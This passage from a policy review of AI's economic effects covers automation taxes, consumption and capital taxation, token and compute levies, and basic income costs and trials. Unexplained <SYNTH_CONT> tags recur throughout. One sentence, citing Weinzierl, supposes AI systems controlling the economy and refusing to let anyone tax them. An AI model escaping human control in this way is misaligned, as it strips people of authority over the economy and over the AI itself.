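| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | 5% to 7% | About zero by year 25 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers take years to change jobs | 7.5% to 10% | Phased out over decades |

The rates are low partly because doubling a small tax roughly doubles the help to workers but quadruples the lost output. The taxes are mostly temporary because affected workers eventually retire or move.

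Taxes this small would do little against AI that is far cheaper than people. In the earlier customer support example, where AI at 50 cents an enquiry limited a worker's pay to $5 an hour, a 10% tax would raise the limit to $5.50. Such a tax would mainly affect tasks where AI is only slightly cheaper than people, which are also the tasks where automation brings the least benefit.

### How far American taxes favour machines

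The government may already be encouraging too much automation by taxing workers more heavily than machines. Suppose an employer pays $100 for some work, and the worker keeps $72 after tax, the least they would accept. A machine could do the same work for $95, including $5 of tax. The employer buys the machine and saves $5, but the country has spent $90 on machinery to avoid $72 worth of effort.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the effective tax rate on labour is 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. They calculate that the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. These would raise employment by 4% and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points, though the welfare gain would equal only 0.38% of consumption. If Congress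 left those taxes alone, a 10% tax on automation would raise employment by 1.1%. They would apply it only to tasks where labour has a comparative advantage over machines, because better machines in tasks that are already automated tend to help workers.

Tax law has since become even more favourable to machines. The 2025 budget act lets firms deduct the full price of equipment and software in the year they buy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that this cut the marginal effective rate on corporate equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and on packaged software from 20.2% to 1.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% above because they use a different method. The service expects the act's changes to raise investment by only about 1.4%.

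In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Adam Michel (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute disputes that the tax system favours machines over workers. He argues that firms have always deducted wages immediately, so letting them do the same for machines is equal treatment. He adds that payroll taxes mostly come out of workers' pay and so don't make them more expensive to hire. He is right about deductions as far as the firm's own taxes go. His point about payroll taxes holds only if people work just as much when their take-home pay falls. If some stop working, or if minimum wages keep pay from falling, employers face higher labour costs and have more reason to automate.

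Sharfuddin (2025), in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement*, argues more narrowly that the tax code favours buying machines over training the people who must use them. The Congressional Research Service's figures don't support this for a firm's own training, which is taxed at the same 1.8% rate as software.

### Deciding what to tax

A tax on robots has to define what counts as a robot, but the same claims software could let an insurer dismiss half its adjusters or let all of them handle twice as many claims. Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), an opinion column, accepts the distinction between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, but argues that writing a policy around it is all but impossible. A levy on firms that automate jobs away would also depend on the firms' own accounts of why they dismissed people, and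 *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* rates such a levy poorly on how easily officials could audit it.

Governments have avoided the problem of defining automation by choosing narrow targets. Nevada taxes autonomous vehicles, and Geneva's parliament considered a tax on self-service checkouts. South Korea reduced an existing tax credit for automation equipment, so it didn't need a new definition. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, cites an evaluation suggesting that the Korean change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. These examples offer little help with general-purpose software.

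Jonathan Choi of Washington University and Paul Connell of Wisconsin propose a sales tax on AI use that rises when real wages fall and becomes a subsidy when wages rise, with an independent body setting the rate, according to TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026). In their model, a fixed AI tax does large damage if AI turns out to help workers overall, and so does a fixed subsidy if AI replaces them. Tying the rate to wages removes the need to classify each product. But real wages also fall because of inflation or recessions, so the body would have to work out how much of any fall was due to AI.

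Slower adoption also means slower growth. In Tabarrok's example, workers break even with 45% of GDP after ten years of 5% growth. If a tax lowered growth to 4%, they would need 49%. Slowing AI would help workers only if it kept their share of income at least a tenth larger than it would otherwise be.

Other countries might not slow down. Michel expects AI development to move abroad, and the column makes a similar point about falling behind competitors. This is a strong objection to taxing data centres and chips, which companies can build elsewhere. It is weaker against a tax on using AI, because the tax would also apply when an American insurer uses a foreign model. Exporters would still lose sales to firms in countries without the tax, and a country that buys software services from abroad might import the automation anyway.

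### Steering innovation

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that when redistribution is costly, a society deciding which technologies to develop should consider their effect on wages as well as on output.

Suppose one invention raises output by $100, with owners gaining $160 and low-paid workers losing $60. Another raises it by $80, with $40 going to each group. If the government could redistribute money without loss, it would choose the first invention and transfer $100 from owners to workers, so that workers gained $40 overall and owners $60. But if taxes discourage so much activity that each dollar workers receive costs owners $1.50, the same transfer leaves owners with a gain of $10. The second invention is then better for owners and just as good for workers.

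Korinek and Stiglitz favour inventions that need more workers, especially low-paid ones. Governments could encourage these through research grants and through what they buy for schools and hospitals. American tax law subsidises companies' research, at an effective tax rate of −47% by the Congressional Research Service's estimate, whether or not the resulting inventions replace workers. Acemoglu and colleagues find a case for redirecting innovation even if taxes on labour and capital were ideal, because work on automation takes effort away from inventions that help workers more.

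Steering automation towards helping workers is difficult because officials would have to predict how a new model will affect dozens of occupations before anyone has used it. Companies would also have a strong incentive to describe their products as helpful to workers.

### Autor's case for middle-class jobs

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, has made the best-known argument that it could be worth steering AI towards helping workers. In a 2024 essay, he argued that computers shrank the middle of the labour market by taking over routine office and factory work while making professionals more valuable. He thinks AI could reverse this by helping people with some training do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and engineers, though he doesn't predict that it will. His example is the American nurse practitioner, a nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs.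 The number of nurse practitioners roughly tripled between 2011 and 2022, and their median pay reached about $126,000.

Several experiments support part of the argument. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, and found that agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents gained little. In a randomised experiment published in 2026, Guillermo Cruces and colleagues gave a business problem to people with more and less education, and access to AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. Dynan and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think AI might reduce inequality.

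But AI doesn't always help weaker workers most. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser, which raised profits and revenues by about 15% for those already doing well and lowered them by about 8% for the rest. Both groups got advice of similar quality, but the weaker entrepreneurs seem to have asked about harder problems. A widely quoted paper on materials scientists also reported that the best benefited most, but MIT, where its author was a student, said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data, so the paper should no longer be used as evidence for either side.

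AI may also make it harder to acquire the judgement that Autor's workers would need. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic, programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those who used AI scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who did not. Among the AI users, those who asked for explanations did better than those who let it write the code, so the effect on learning may depend on how people use AI.

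Helping beginners perform better doesn't guarantee that anyone will hire them. Brynjolfsson's later payroll study found a growing shortfall in jobs for people in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI, and call centres, where AI helped beginners most, now employ fewer people. If an AI assistant lets one agent do the work of two, an employer may keep only one. The outcome Autor describes requires demand to grow as expert help becomes cheaper. That is plausible for medical care, which many people go without, but less so for insurance claims.

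Even if demand grows, existing experts could lose, because opening a profession to more people lowers the pay of those who trained longest to enter it. In a 2026 paper with Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Autor concluded that only technologies that create new tasks for people are unambiguously good for workers. Technologies that spread expertise more widely can help or hurt workers.

The argument also assumes that a person with AI does better than AI alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4, then a leading model, scored 76%, and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The cases were written summaries, with no patient to examine, but the results suggest that adding a person can make diagnosis worse. Nurse practitioners might still have work examining and reassuring patients,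 but diagnosis would no longer be a reason to pay them more.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect steering to become more valuable at first, as technology lowers the demand for labour, and then less valuable once labour is worth little. After that, they would rely more on redistribution and would direct innovation towards improving people's lives rather than making workers more productive. Growiec and colleagues argue that in an economy where AI can do every essential task, only policies that affect who owns the machines, or who receives the income from them, would reduce inequality.

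## Raising tax revenue when wages shrink

Taxes could transfer income from the owners of machines to everyone else, but governments now raise most of their money from people's pay. If AI shrank wages, revenue could fall just as more people needed help.

Individual income tax and payroll taxes brought in 84% of US federal revenue in 2024, according to the RAND report *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026). This figure somewhat overstates the dependence on wages, because individual income tax also covers dividends, interest and capital gains. Other rich countries rely a little less on taxing pay. Across the OECD, income tax and social security contributions supply about half of revenue, and taxes on consumption about 30%.

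Tax revenue would fall most if highly paid office jobs were lost, because an American employee on $200,000 pays more than nine times as much federal income tax as one on $50,000. Price and Suresh also simulate a transition in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce, and find that the shock to the budget would be like that of a recession even if those people found new jobs at similar pay.

Taxes on company profits would replace only part of the revenue lost from taxes on wages. If a few firms controlled AI and charged high prices for it, most of the displaced workers' wages would become profit, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to collect as much as the government had collected from those wages. If competition pushed the price of AI down to its running cost, there would be little profit to tax. Falling prices could then shrink incomes in dollars, while the government's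 debts stayed the same.

Economic growth can raise tax revenue even as a shift from wages to capital income reduces revenue as a share of GDP. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%, and workers receive 60 of a GDP of 100. Revenue is 24. If GDP doubles while labour's share falls to 40%, revenue rises to 42 but falls from 24% of GDP to 21%.

### How far labour's share could fall before revenue did

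In May 2026 ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, published *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, which argues that the worry is overstated. ITIF starts with a labour share of 57% and revenue of $4.7 trillion, which growth alone would lift to about $4.9 trillion a year later. Labour's share would have to drop to about 52% within the year to cancel that gain. For revenue to stay below its starting level, the share would have to fall to 47% in the second year and 21% by the tenth. It has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years, and ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations as they have before.

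The 21% figure depends partly on ITIF's growth rate, which includes inflation and is about 4.5% a year judging by its results. Revenue that stayed at $4.7 trillion for ten years would buy roughly a fifth less at the end. In constant prices, with growth of 2% a year, the threshold in the tenth year is about 39%.

ITIF also measures revenue in dollars rather than as a share of GDP. At its threshold of 21%, revenue would have fallen from 17% of GDP to 11%. A government could then, at best, pay for the same services as before, even though the economy would be one and a half times as large.

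ITIF's last assumption, that income moving from workers to owners brings in no extra tax, makes the tax base look weaker than it is. If owners paid the 15% that Dynan and colleagues estimate for income from AI, revenue would still be about 16% of GDP even if labour's share fell to zero. But ITIF puts the tax rate on labour at only 17%, well below the broader measure Acemoglu and colleagues use. With labour taxed at 28%, which is within their range, and capital at 15%, losing the whole labour share would reduce revenue by more than 7% of GDP.

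ITIF is probably right that the present trend doesn't threaten revenue in dollars. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labour's share fell by about 0.9 points over the past year, far faster than ITIF's historical average. Ten more years like that would take ITIF's 57% down to 48%, still above either threshold. Transformative AI could cause a much faster fall. But even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth keeps total pay about where it would have been without AI, so taxes on pay would raise roughly as much as they would have without it. The larger problem in that scenario is the cost of compensating cognitive workers, and taxes on wages are a poor way to fund that compensation.

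### The ceiling on wage taxes

A government could respond to shrinking wages by taxing them more heavily, but people work less as the tax rises. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a wage tax can raise:

maximum revenue ÷ GDP = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay. If it is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%, and the formula gives:

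| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most it can raise, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

American governments at all levels collect about 25% of GDP. No wage tax could raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%. The practical limit would be reached far sooner, because at a rate of 77% people would work about half as much as they would without the tax.

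### Taxing what people buy

While people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would move the main burden from earning to spending. A steady tax on consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on the wealth people already own:

equivalent rate on wages and existing wealth = consumption tax ÷ (1 + consumption tax)

By this formula, a 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth. Suppose someone earns $100, pays 20% of it in tax and invests the other $80 until it has grown by half. She can then buy $120 worth of goods. If she instead pays no tax on her earnings but 25% on her purchases, she invests $100, ends up with $150 and can again buy $120 worth of goods. In both cases her savings earn 50%. A 20% tax on her investment gain would cut that return to 40% and give her less reason to save. In their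 model, Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government can replace a tax on ordinary investment returns with a consumption tax and leave everyone better off.

Unlike a wage tax, a consumption tax also reaches people who live off their wealth, so it can keep raising revenue as wages decline. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a tax of about 37.5% on all consumption could replace every existing American tax.

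Poorer households spend more of their income, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of what they earn. The usual remedy is to return some of the revenue as an equal payment to everyone. With a 25% tax and a $10,000 payment to each adult, someone who spent $20,000 before tax would gain $5,000 overall, and someone who spent $1 million would lose $240,000. Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax used in this way reduces inequality, but by less than a tax on capital or AI.

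In a model with no labour, very high consumption taxes and equal payments could bring everyone close to the same standard of living without discouraging saving. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a direction rather than a target. High rates encourage people to buy on the black market or do more for themselves, for example by washing dishes by hand because a dishwasher costs too much. Governments might then do better to tax different goods at different rates, an approach most economists currently consider not worth the trouble.

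The tax also doesn't reach wealth until its owner spends it. If the richest families reinvested most of their income, as Trammell and Patel expect, and consumption fell from two-thirds of national income to 40%, the 37.5% tax would raise 15% of GDP instead of 25%. Those families could still use their unspent wealth to gain political influence. Korinek and Lockwood accept that governments may need to tax ordinary returns to capital as well once consumption taxes reach their practical limits.

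Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, also expects consumption taxes to grow, but thinks this would be less disruptive than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, which firms collect at each stage of production and consumers ultimately pay. Even the American income tax works much like a consumption tax for most households, because it exempts many kinds of saving. Weinzierl worries more about people who lose their occupations. He would explore spending the revenue on large negative tax rates, which add to people's earnings, to reward meaningful work that pays little or nothing today. This would help people who found something useful to do, but a government would have to decide which activities counted as work.

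### Replacing payroll taxes

A government could start by shifting away from payroll taxes, which fall only on human work. An American insurer that pays an adjuster $70,000 owes another $5,355 in payroll tax, and the adjuster owes the same amount from her salary. Neither tax applies if software does the job. A consumption tax would be the same whether a person or a machine made the product.

Dynan and colleagues estimate that eliminating American payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%. These taxes raise about 6% of GDP, which a tax of around 9% on all consumption would replace. Workers would gain on average, but people who live on savings would lose. A retired couple spending $40,000 a year from their savings could buy about $3,300 less. Their Social Security pension would rise with prices, offsetting the tax on the spending it funds. Dynan and colleagues also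 describe a value-added tax that exempts moderate amounts of consumption, so that it falls mainly on people with a lot of capital, but it would need a higher rate to raise the same money.

The main objection to replacing payroll taxes with general taxes is political. Americans see Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for older people, as benefits they have earned by paying in. Dynan and colleagues warn that funding these programmes from general taxes would undermine that belief, which has helped protect them from cuts. The objection weakens as wages shrink, because payroll taxes would then raise too little to pay for the benefits anyway. A country that expected this could replace payroll taxes gradually, while recording people's earnings so that their pensions didn't change.

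### Rents and normal returns

ITIF warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI, equipment and research. It notes that American semiconductor companies spend about 17.7% of their revenue on research and rely heavily on past earnings to fund it. The size of this effect depends on which part of a company's income the government taxes.

The normal return is what investors need to earn before they will invest. Anything above it is an economic rent, such as monopoly profit. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if it earns 8% a year, and it earns 20%. The government could tax the extra 12 points at a high rate and the investors would still build. A 50% tax on the whole return would leave them with 10%, enough to build this one, but they would cancel another that earned 12% before tax.

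Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing rents heavily and normal returns lightly or not at all. In theory, a cash-flow tax does this automatically. It lets a firm deduct the full cost of an investment at once, but not the interest on its loans. At a rate of 25%, a firm that invests $100 saves $25 in tax, so the government in effect contributes $25 and the owners $75. If the project brings back $108 a year later, the owners keep $81 after tax, a return of 8% on their $75. The government earns the same 8% on its $25, so the tax takes nothing from the owners' normal return. If the project brings back $140, the government gets $35, far more than a normal return on its $25.

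For this to work, the government must also pay out when investments fail, which few tax systems do fully. High profits can also be a reward for risk. If nine in ten AI companies go bankrupt, investors will fund them only if they expect to keep a large gain from the one that succeeds. Taxing this gain as pure rent would discourage investment in new companies. Officials could more easily identify rents from things in fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum and orbital slots for satellites. Even then they could make mistakes. The known deposits of the rare earths used in computing hardware are fixed today, for example, but high prices would encourage companies to look for more.

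Trying to separate rents from normal returns becomes more worthwhile as capital takes a larger share of income. Korinek and Lockwood find that if a government can't tell the two apart, the best tax on all capital income is higher than it would be if there were no rents.

Nearly all rich countries tax profits, dividends, interest and capital gains, although standard models advise against taxing the normal return to capital. Weinzierl disagrees with the purpose these models usually assume for taxation. He argues that taxes on capital income also lead citizens to see the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit may be much larger than the cost in lost investment. If AI made its owners enormously rich, this argument for taxing them would be even stronger.

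### Taxes aimed at AI

Politicians have been more interested in taxing AI itself. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation that American governments have proposed or could adopt. One bill would tax AI tokens to fund work in construction, infrastructure and care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross receipts of data centres and end several of their tax breaks, according to the American law firm Akin in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

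Many governments currently subsidise data centres. Ohio exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax and expected to lose $136 million in 2026. TechRadar's *'They seem to have more money than God'* reports that the actual loss was $1.6 billion, or just over 5% of the state's tax revenue. Virginia and Georgia each lost almost $2 billion. Where data centres are taxed, the revenue can be substantial. Property tax from them helped Loudoun County, Virginia, reduce residents' taxes in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

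The main options differ in who would bear the cost and how people could escape it:

| Tax | What the government taxes | Who probably ends up paying | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Profits, dividends, interest and gains on assets | Owners at first, and some workers if firms invest less | Delay selling assets, leave them to heirs, or report profits abroad |
| Wealth | Everything a rich person owns, usually every year | Owners | Move away, or understate the value of private companies |
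| Land | The value of a site without its buildings | Whoever owns the land when the tax begins | Claim that the buildings account for most of the value |
| Compute | Chips and the computers that use them | Chip owners at first, then AI users as firms build fewer data centres | Build data centres in another country |
| Tokens | AI output, by quantity or price | AI users | Run models on their own machines, or hide the price of AI in a larger package |
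| Energy | The electricity that data centres use | AI users, and households too if the tax is general | Use less power for each task, or build elsewhere |

A better tax on capital income would probably raise the most in the near term, because the gains from AI will appear as capital income whichever firms earn them. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues for this approach over a tax that singles out AI. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that existing taxes already reach about 60% of the economic income of the richest 0.1% of Americans. Raising rates and ending the rule that wipes out capital gains tax when the owner dies would therefore raise money without a new system for valuing assets.

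Wealth taxes also reach gains that owners never cash in. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman supported a proposal in California to take 5% of billionaires' wealth over five years. They drew on estimates that these billionaires had been paying about 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax. But it is unclear whether the US Constitution allows a federal wealth tax, and billionaires can move out of a state that adopts one.

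Land is the hardest tax base to move and the safest to tax, since a tax doesn't reduce the amount of it, but the base is small. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of income and that this share has been flat. That share might rise if data centres, factories and power plants competed for sites. Electricity use is easy to measure with existing meters. Taxing it encourages engineers to make AI more efficient, but each gain in efficiency reduces the revenue per task.

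Korinek and Lockwood would hold off on taxing compute while people still consume most output, because chips are capital that firms can make more of, and a tax would lead them to make fewer. Firms could also avoid the tax by building data centers abroad. President Trump has threatened American companies with "a tremendous tax" if they do, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. Growiec and colleagues describe a system in which governments cap the production of compute and robots, auction permits to make them and pay the proceeds to citizens. This charge would be harder to avoid, because companies would have to pay it before building anything.

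### Why a token tax could fade

A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models, charged per unit of text processed or as a percentage of the price. Korinek and Lockwood would apply it only to consumers. If a law firm paid the tax when it used AI to draft a contract, it would add the cost to its client's bill, and the client would add it to the price of its own products. A general consumption tax would tax the value of the firm's AI use once, when a household bought the final product.

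Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality more than a capital tax does at first, because so few people own AI companies. But they expect it to be the least effective policy they survey in the long run, because they think hardware will become the scarce input and software's share of income will shrink. Suppose businesses pay $1 trillion a year for AI software. The software becomes ten times as plentiful while the machines that run it only double, so software's price falls by 95%. Businesses now pay $500 billion for it, and a 10% tax brings in $50 billion instead of $100 billion, although the economy has grown. The owners of the scarce machines collect the difference. In their framework, the tax base eventually fades even if some tasks still need people.

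Real token taxes may last longer than this model implies. The price of a token also covers the chips and electricity that produce it, so a tax on the price reaches part of the income from hardware. This holds only while customers buy software and computing power together. A firm that owned its chips and ran a free AI model on them would pay no token tax, which would give other firms a reason to do the same. AI companies could also set an artificially low price for tokens and earn their money elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues note that the price of AI services is easier to manipulate than the rent on physical capital.

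### What a levy on AI companies would raise

A 5% tax on AI companies' sales would avoid the need to count tokens, but would raise little at their current size. The amount depends on what counts as AI revenue, since Google, for example, builds AI into its search and cloud services. Suppose, for illustration, that the main developers took in $200 billion in 2026. The tax would raise $10 billion, about 0.03% of American GDP or $30 a person. Paying 3 million unemployed people half of a $70,000 salary would cost more than ten times as much. To raise 1% of GDP, the tax would need sales of $6.6 trillion, equal to a fifth of GDP.

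A levy on sales is also charged whether or not a company makes a profit. A 5% levy would take half the profit of a developer with $100 of revenue and $90 of costs, but only a tenth of the profit of one with $50 of costs. The tax would therefore be hardest on the companies with the smallest rents, and could help the most profitable one drive out its rivals. Ending tax breaks for data centres would avoid this problem but raise similarly little. Akin cites an estimate that denying AI data centres an immediate deduction for their equipment would bring in $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year.

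### When machines use most of the output

Consumption taxes ultimately depend on people consuming. Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems produce almost everything and use most of it to build more data centres, power plants and robots. Brookings gives the example of AI systems that run companies by themselves, reinvest the surplus and so show little taxable profit. Taxes on wages and household spending would then not reach most of the economy.

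The only remaining way to get income to people would be to take some of the capital itself each year. This works like harvesting a forest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best rate is:

τ = 1 − β

where τ is the share of the capital stock that the government takes each year, and β is how much people value consumption next year compared with the same consumption now. If a dollar's worth next year is worth 96 cents to them today, the best rate is 4%. It doesn't depend on how productive the machines are or what the AI systems are trying to achieve. A more patient society would take less and let the capital grow.

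That result relies on a particular assumption about how willing people are to wait. If they care more about having similar amounts in the present and the future, they will want a larger share of a fast-growing economy early on. The more general formula is:

τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1)

where G is how much the capital would multiply in a year without the tax, and σ is people's willingness to trade consumption now for consumption later. When σ is 1 this reduces to the simple rule. With σ at 0.5 and capital growing by 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%.

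Suppose $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year. A 4% harvest gives people $4.80 and leaves $115.20 to grow, while an 11% harvest gives them $13.20 and leaves $106.80. Because both rates apply to the whole stock of capital, the 4% harvest takes nearly a quarter of the year's gain and the 11% harvest takes two-thirds. The lower rate would pay more each year only after about 14 years. People without wages or savings might not be able to wait that long, which is a reason to choose the higher rate even in a patient society.

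Korinek and Lockwood think corporate income tax could provide the legal basis for taxing AI systems, since it already applies to entities that aren't people. But current rules let firms deduct depreciation and interest, which leaves most of the normal return on investment untaxed, and a tax on AI systems would have to cover that return. Taxes on compute and robots would also become useful at this point, because these would be the AI systems' assets.

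Weinzierl thinks taxing capital would be fairly easy if people were still in charge of AI, because such a rich economy could spare some investment. He doubts that taxation would mean much if AI systems controlled the economy, and asks why they would allow anyone to tax them. The harvesting rule is more useful if people keep control of AI but a few owners have all they want and let their companies reinvest nearly everything.

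## Paying everyone: basic income and free services

The simplest way for a government to share what it collected from the owners of machines would be a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment of the same amount to everyone, without conditions. It would reach people whom the programmes for displaced workers miss, such as a 22-year-old who never got a first job, and nobody would have to establish whether AI had caused their lack of work. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has adopted a UBI permanently.

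Amodei supports measures such as UBI if AI permanently lowers demand for labour. According to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026), he suggests funding them by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. The choice matters to Anthropic because a higher capital gains tax would spread the cost to investors in every industry.

### Why the tax matters more than the payment

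Suppose a country has three people: one with no income, a worker who earns $50,000 and an owner who receives $200,000 in dividends. The government pays each of them $12,000 a year, which costs $36,000. It could raise the money with a 14.4% tax on all income or a 72% tax on wages alone:

| Person | Income before | Income after, if all income is taxed | Income after, if only wages are taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
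| No income | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Worker | $50,000 | $54,800 | $26,000 |
| Owner | $200,000 | $183,200 | $212,000 |

A basic income pays everyone the same amount however it is funded, but funding it with a tax on wages makes owners richer at workers' expense. Growiec and colleagues show formally that adding an equal sum to everyone's income leaves the variance of incomes unchanged, so the effect on inequality depends on the tax. If wages were disappearing, a basic income would have to draw on capital income or owners' spending.

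With a flat tax, each person ends up with:

final income = payment + (1 − tax rate) × other income

A negative income tax uses the same formula but pays or collects only the difference between the grant and the tax. The tax office would send the worker $4,800 and collect $16,800 from the owner, and all three people would have the incomes in the table's third column. The government would handle much less money, so the programme would look smaller in the budget. But officials would need to know each person's income before paying, so someone who lost her job might wait weeks for help, whereas a basic income would already be arriving.

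Means-tested benefits also shrink as income rises, but usually much faster. If a $12,000 benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it runs out at $24,000, whereas the flat tax above leaves people better off until they earn about $83,000. Fast withdrawal saves money but weakens the reward for working. In *Removing Welfare Traps*, Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) calculated that unemployed Finns on ordinary benefits who took a job at €2,000 a month would lose 66% of their pay to taxes and lower benefits, leaving about €690. On a basic income they would lose 43% and keep about €1,150. Finland did not raise taxes to pay for its basic income experiment, but a national scheme would need higher taxes, which would cancel part of that gain.

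Means testing also directs money to the people with the least. Dynan and colleagues cite a review by the economists Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, who concluded that a basic income would give a much larger share of its money to middle-income households, and to people without children or disabilities, than existing programmes do. If it replaced those programmes without extra money, many poor people would receive less.

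### The cost of $1,000 a month

The United States has roughly 270 million adults and a GDP of about $33 trillion. Paying each adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year, or 9.8% of GDP. If GDP doubled and the payment and population stayed the same, the cost would be 4.9% of GDP.

Much of this money would return to the people who paid it in tax. On Barr's figures, the richest fifth of households receive 52% of income, so under a flat tax on all income they would pay 52% of the cost. If they made up a fifth of adults, they would receive 20% of the payments. Their net contribution would be about $1 trillion, or 3.1% of GDP, which is roughly the amount the scheme would move from richer to poorer households.

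AI could raise the net cost by concentrating income, because fewer people would then pay for their own payments. If the richest fifth received 80% of income, they would bear 60% of the cost after subtracting what they got back:

| Cost of $12,000 a year for each adult | GDP of $33 trillion | GDP of $66 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Net, if the top fifth receives 52% of income | 3.1% | 1.6% |
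| Net, if the top fifth receives 80% of income | 5.9% | 2.9% |

Doubling GDP while concentrating income this much would therefore leave the net cost, as a share of GDP, about where it is today.

The net cost is the better measure of what richer people would give up, but the gross cost determines tax rates. If two-thirds of GDP were taxable, the government would need about 15 cents from each taxable dollar on top of existing taxes. Some people would work or invest less as a result, including many whose payment exactly covered their extra tax.

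A payment of $1,000 a month is also too small to live on in most of the country. Dynan and colleagues consider $15,000 a year per person, which is still slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone. That would cost over $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. Scrapping existing benefits would recover some of the money, but many pensioners would be worse off. The average Social Security retirement pension is more than $22,500 a year, so a typical pensioner who received $1,000 a month instead would lose over $10,000 a year.

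### Keeping up with growth

A payment fixed in cash loses value as prices rise. Iran probably came closest to a national basic income when it cut energy subsidies in 2010 and began paying most of its people 455,000 rials a month. The government left the amount unchanged for years, and inflation destroyed most of its value.

If the payment rose only with prices, it would keep its purchasing power, but recipients would fall behind everyone else in a fast-growing economy. Tabarrok's technological optimist expects the economy to grow 10% a year for ten years while labour's share of GDP falls from 60% to 22.9%. Over that decade, a payment of $12,000 in today's money would shrink from 9.8% of GDP per adult to 3.8%. If the government tied the payment to GDP, it would rise to about $31,000 and stay at 9.8%.

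Tying the payment to capital income would raise it to about $60,000, or 19% of GDP per adult, because capital's share of GDP would have almost doubled. The extra nine percentage points would replace about a quarter of the share that workers had lost, and the government would not need to predict the loss. If AI turned out to help workers and capital's share fell, the payment would grow more slowly than GDP, but people would have better wages.

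Growiec and colleagues find that a basic income funded by a capital tax has a lasting effect on inequality only if it rises with capital income. They expect capital owners to lobby for tying the payment to something that grows more slowly. Capital income also drops sharply in some recessions, when people need the money most. Governments could smooth the payment by averaging the income behind it over several years, as Alaska does with the dividend it pays residents from its oil fund.

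### What happened when people received cash

Most trials of unconditional cash have tested whether recipients stop working. American cities, charities and researchers ran at least 122 trials between 2017 and 2025, paying about $481 million to more than 40,000 people. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviews them for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. In the 30 randomised trials with employment results, recipients were on average 0.8 percentage points more likely to have a job than the control group. In the four of those trials with at least 500 recipients, they were 3.2 points less likely. The larger trials deserve more weight, because half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer, and on average more than a third of participants dropped out before the end.

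*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest and most careful trials, which took place in Texas and Illinois and was partly funded by Altman. The trial gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%. Recipients became 3.9 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work, and worked one to two hours less a week. Their own income, not counting the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year. Their partners also worked fewer hours, so for each dollar a household received, its other income fell by 29 cents.

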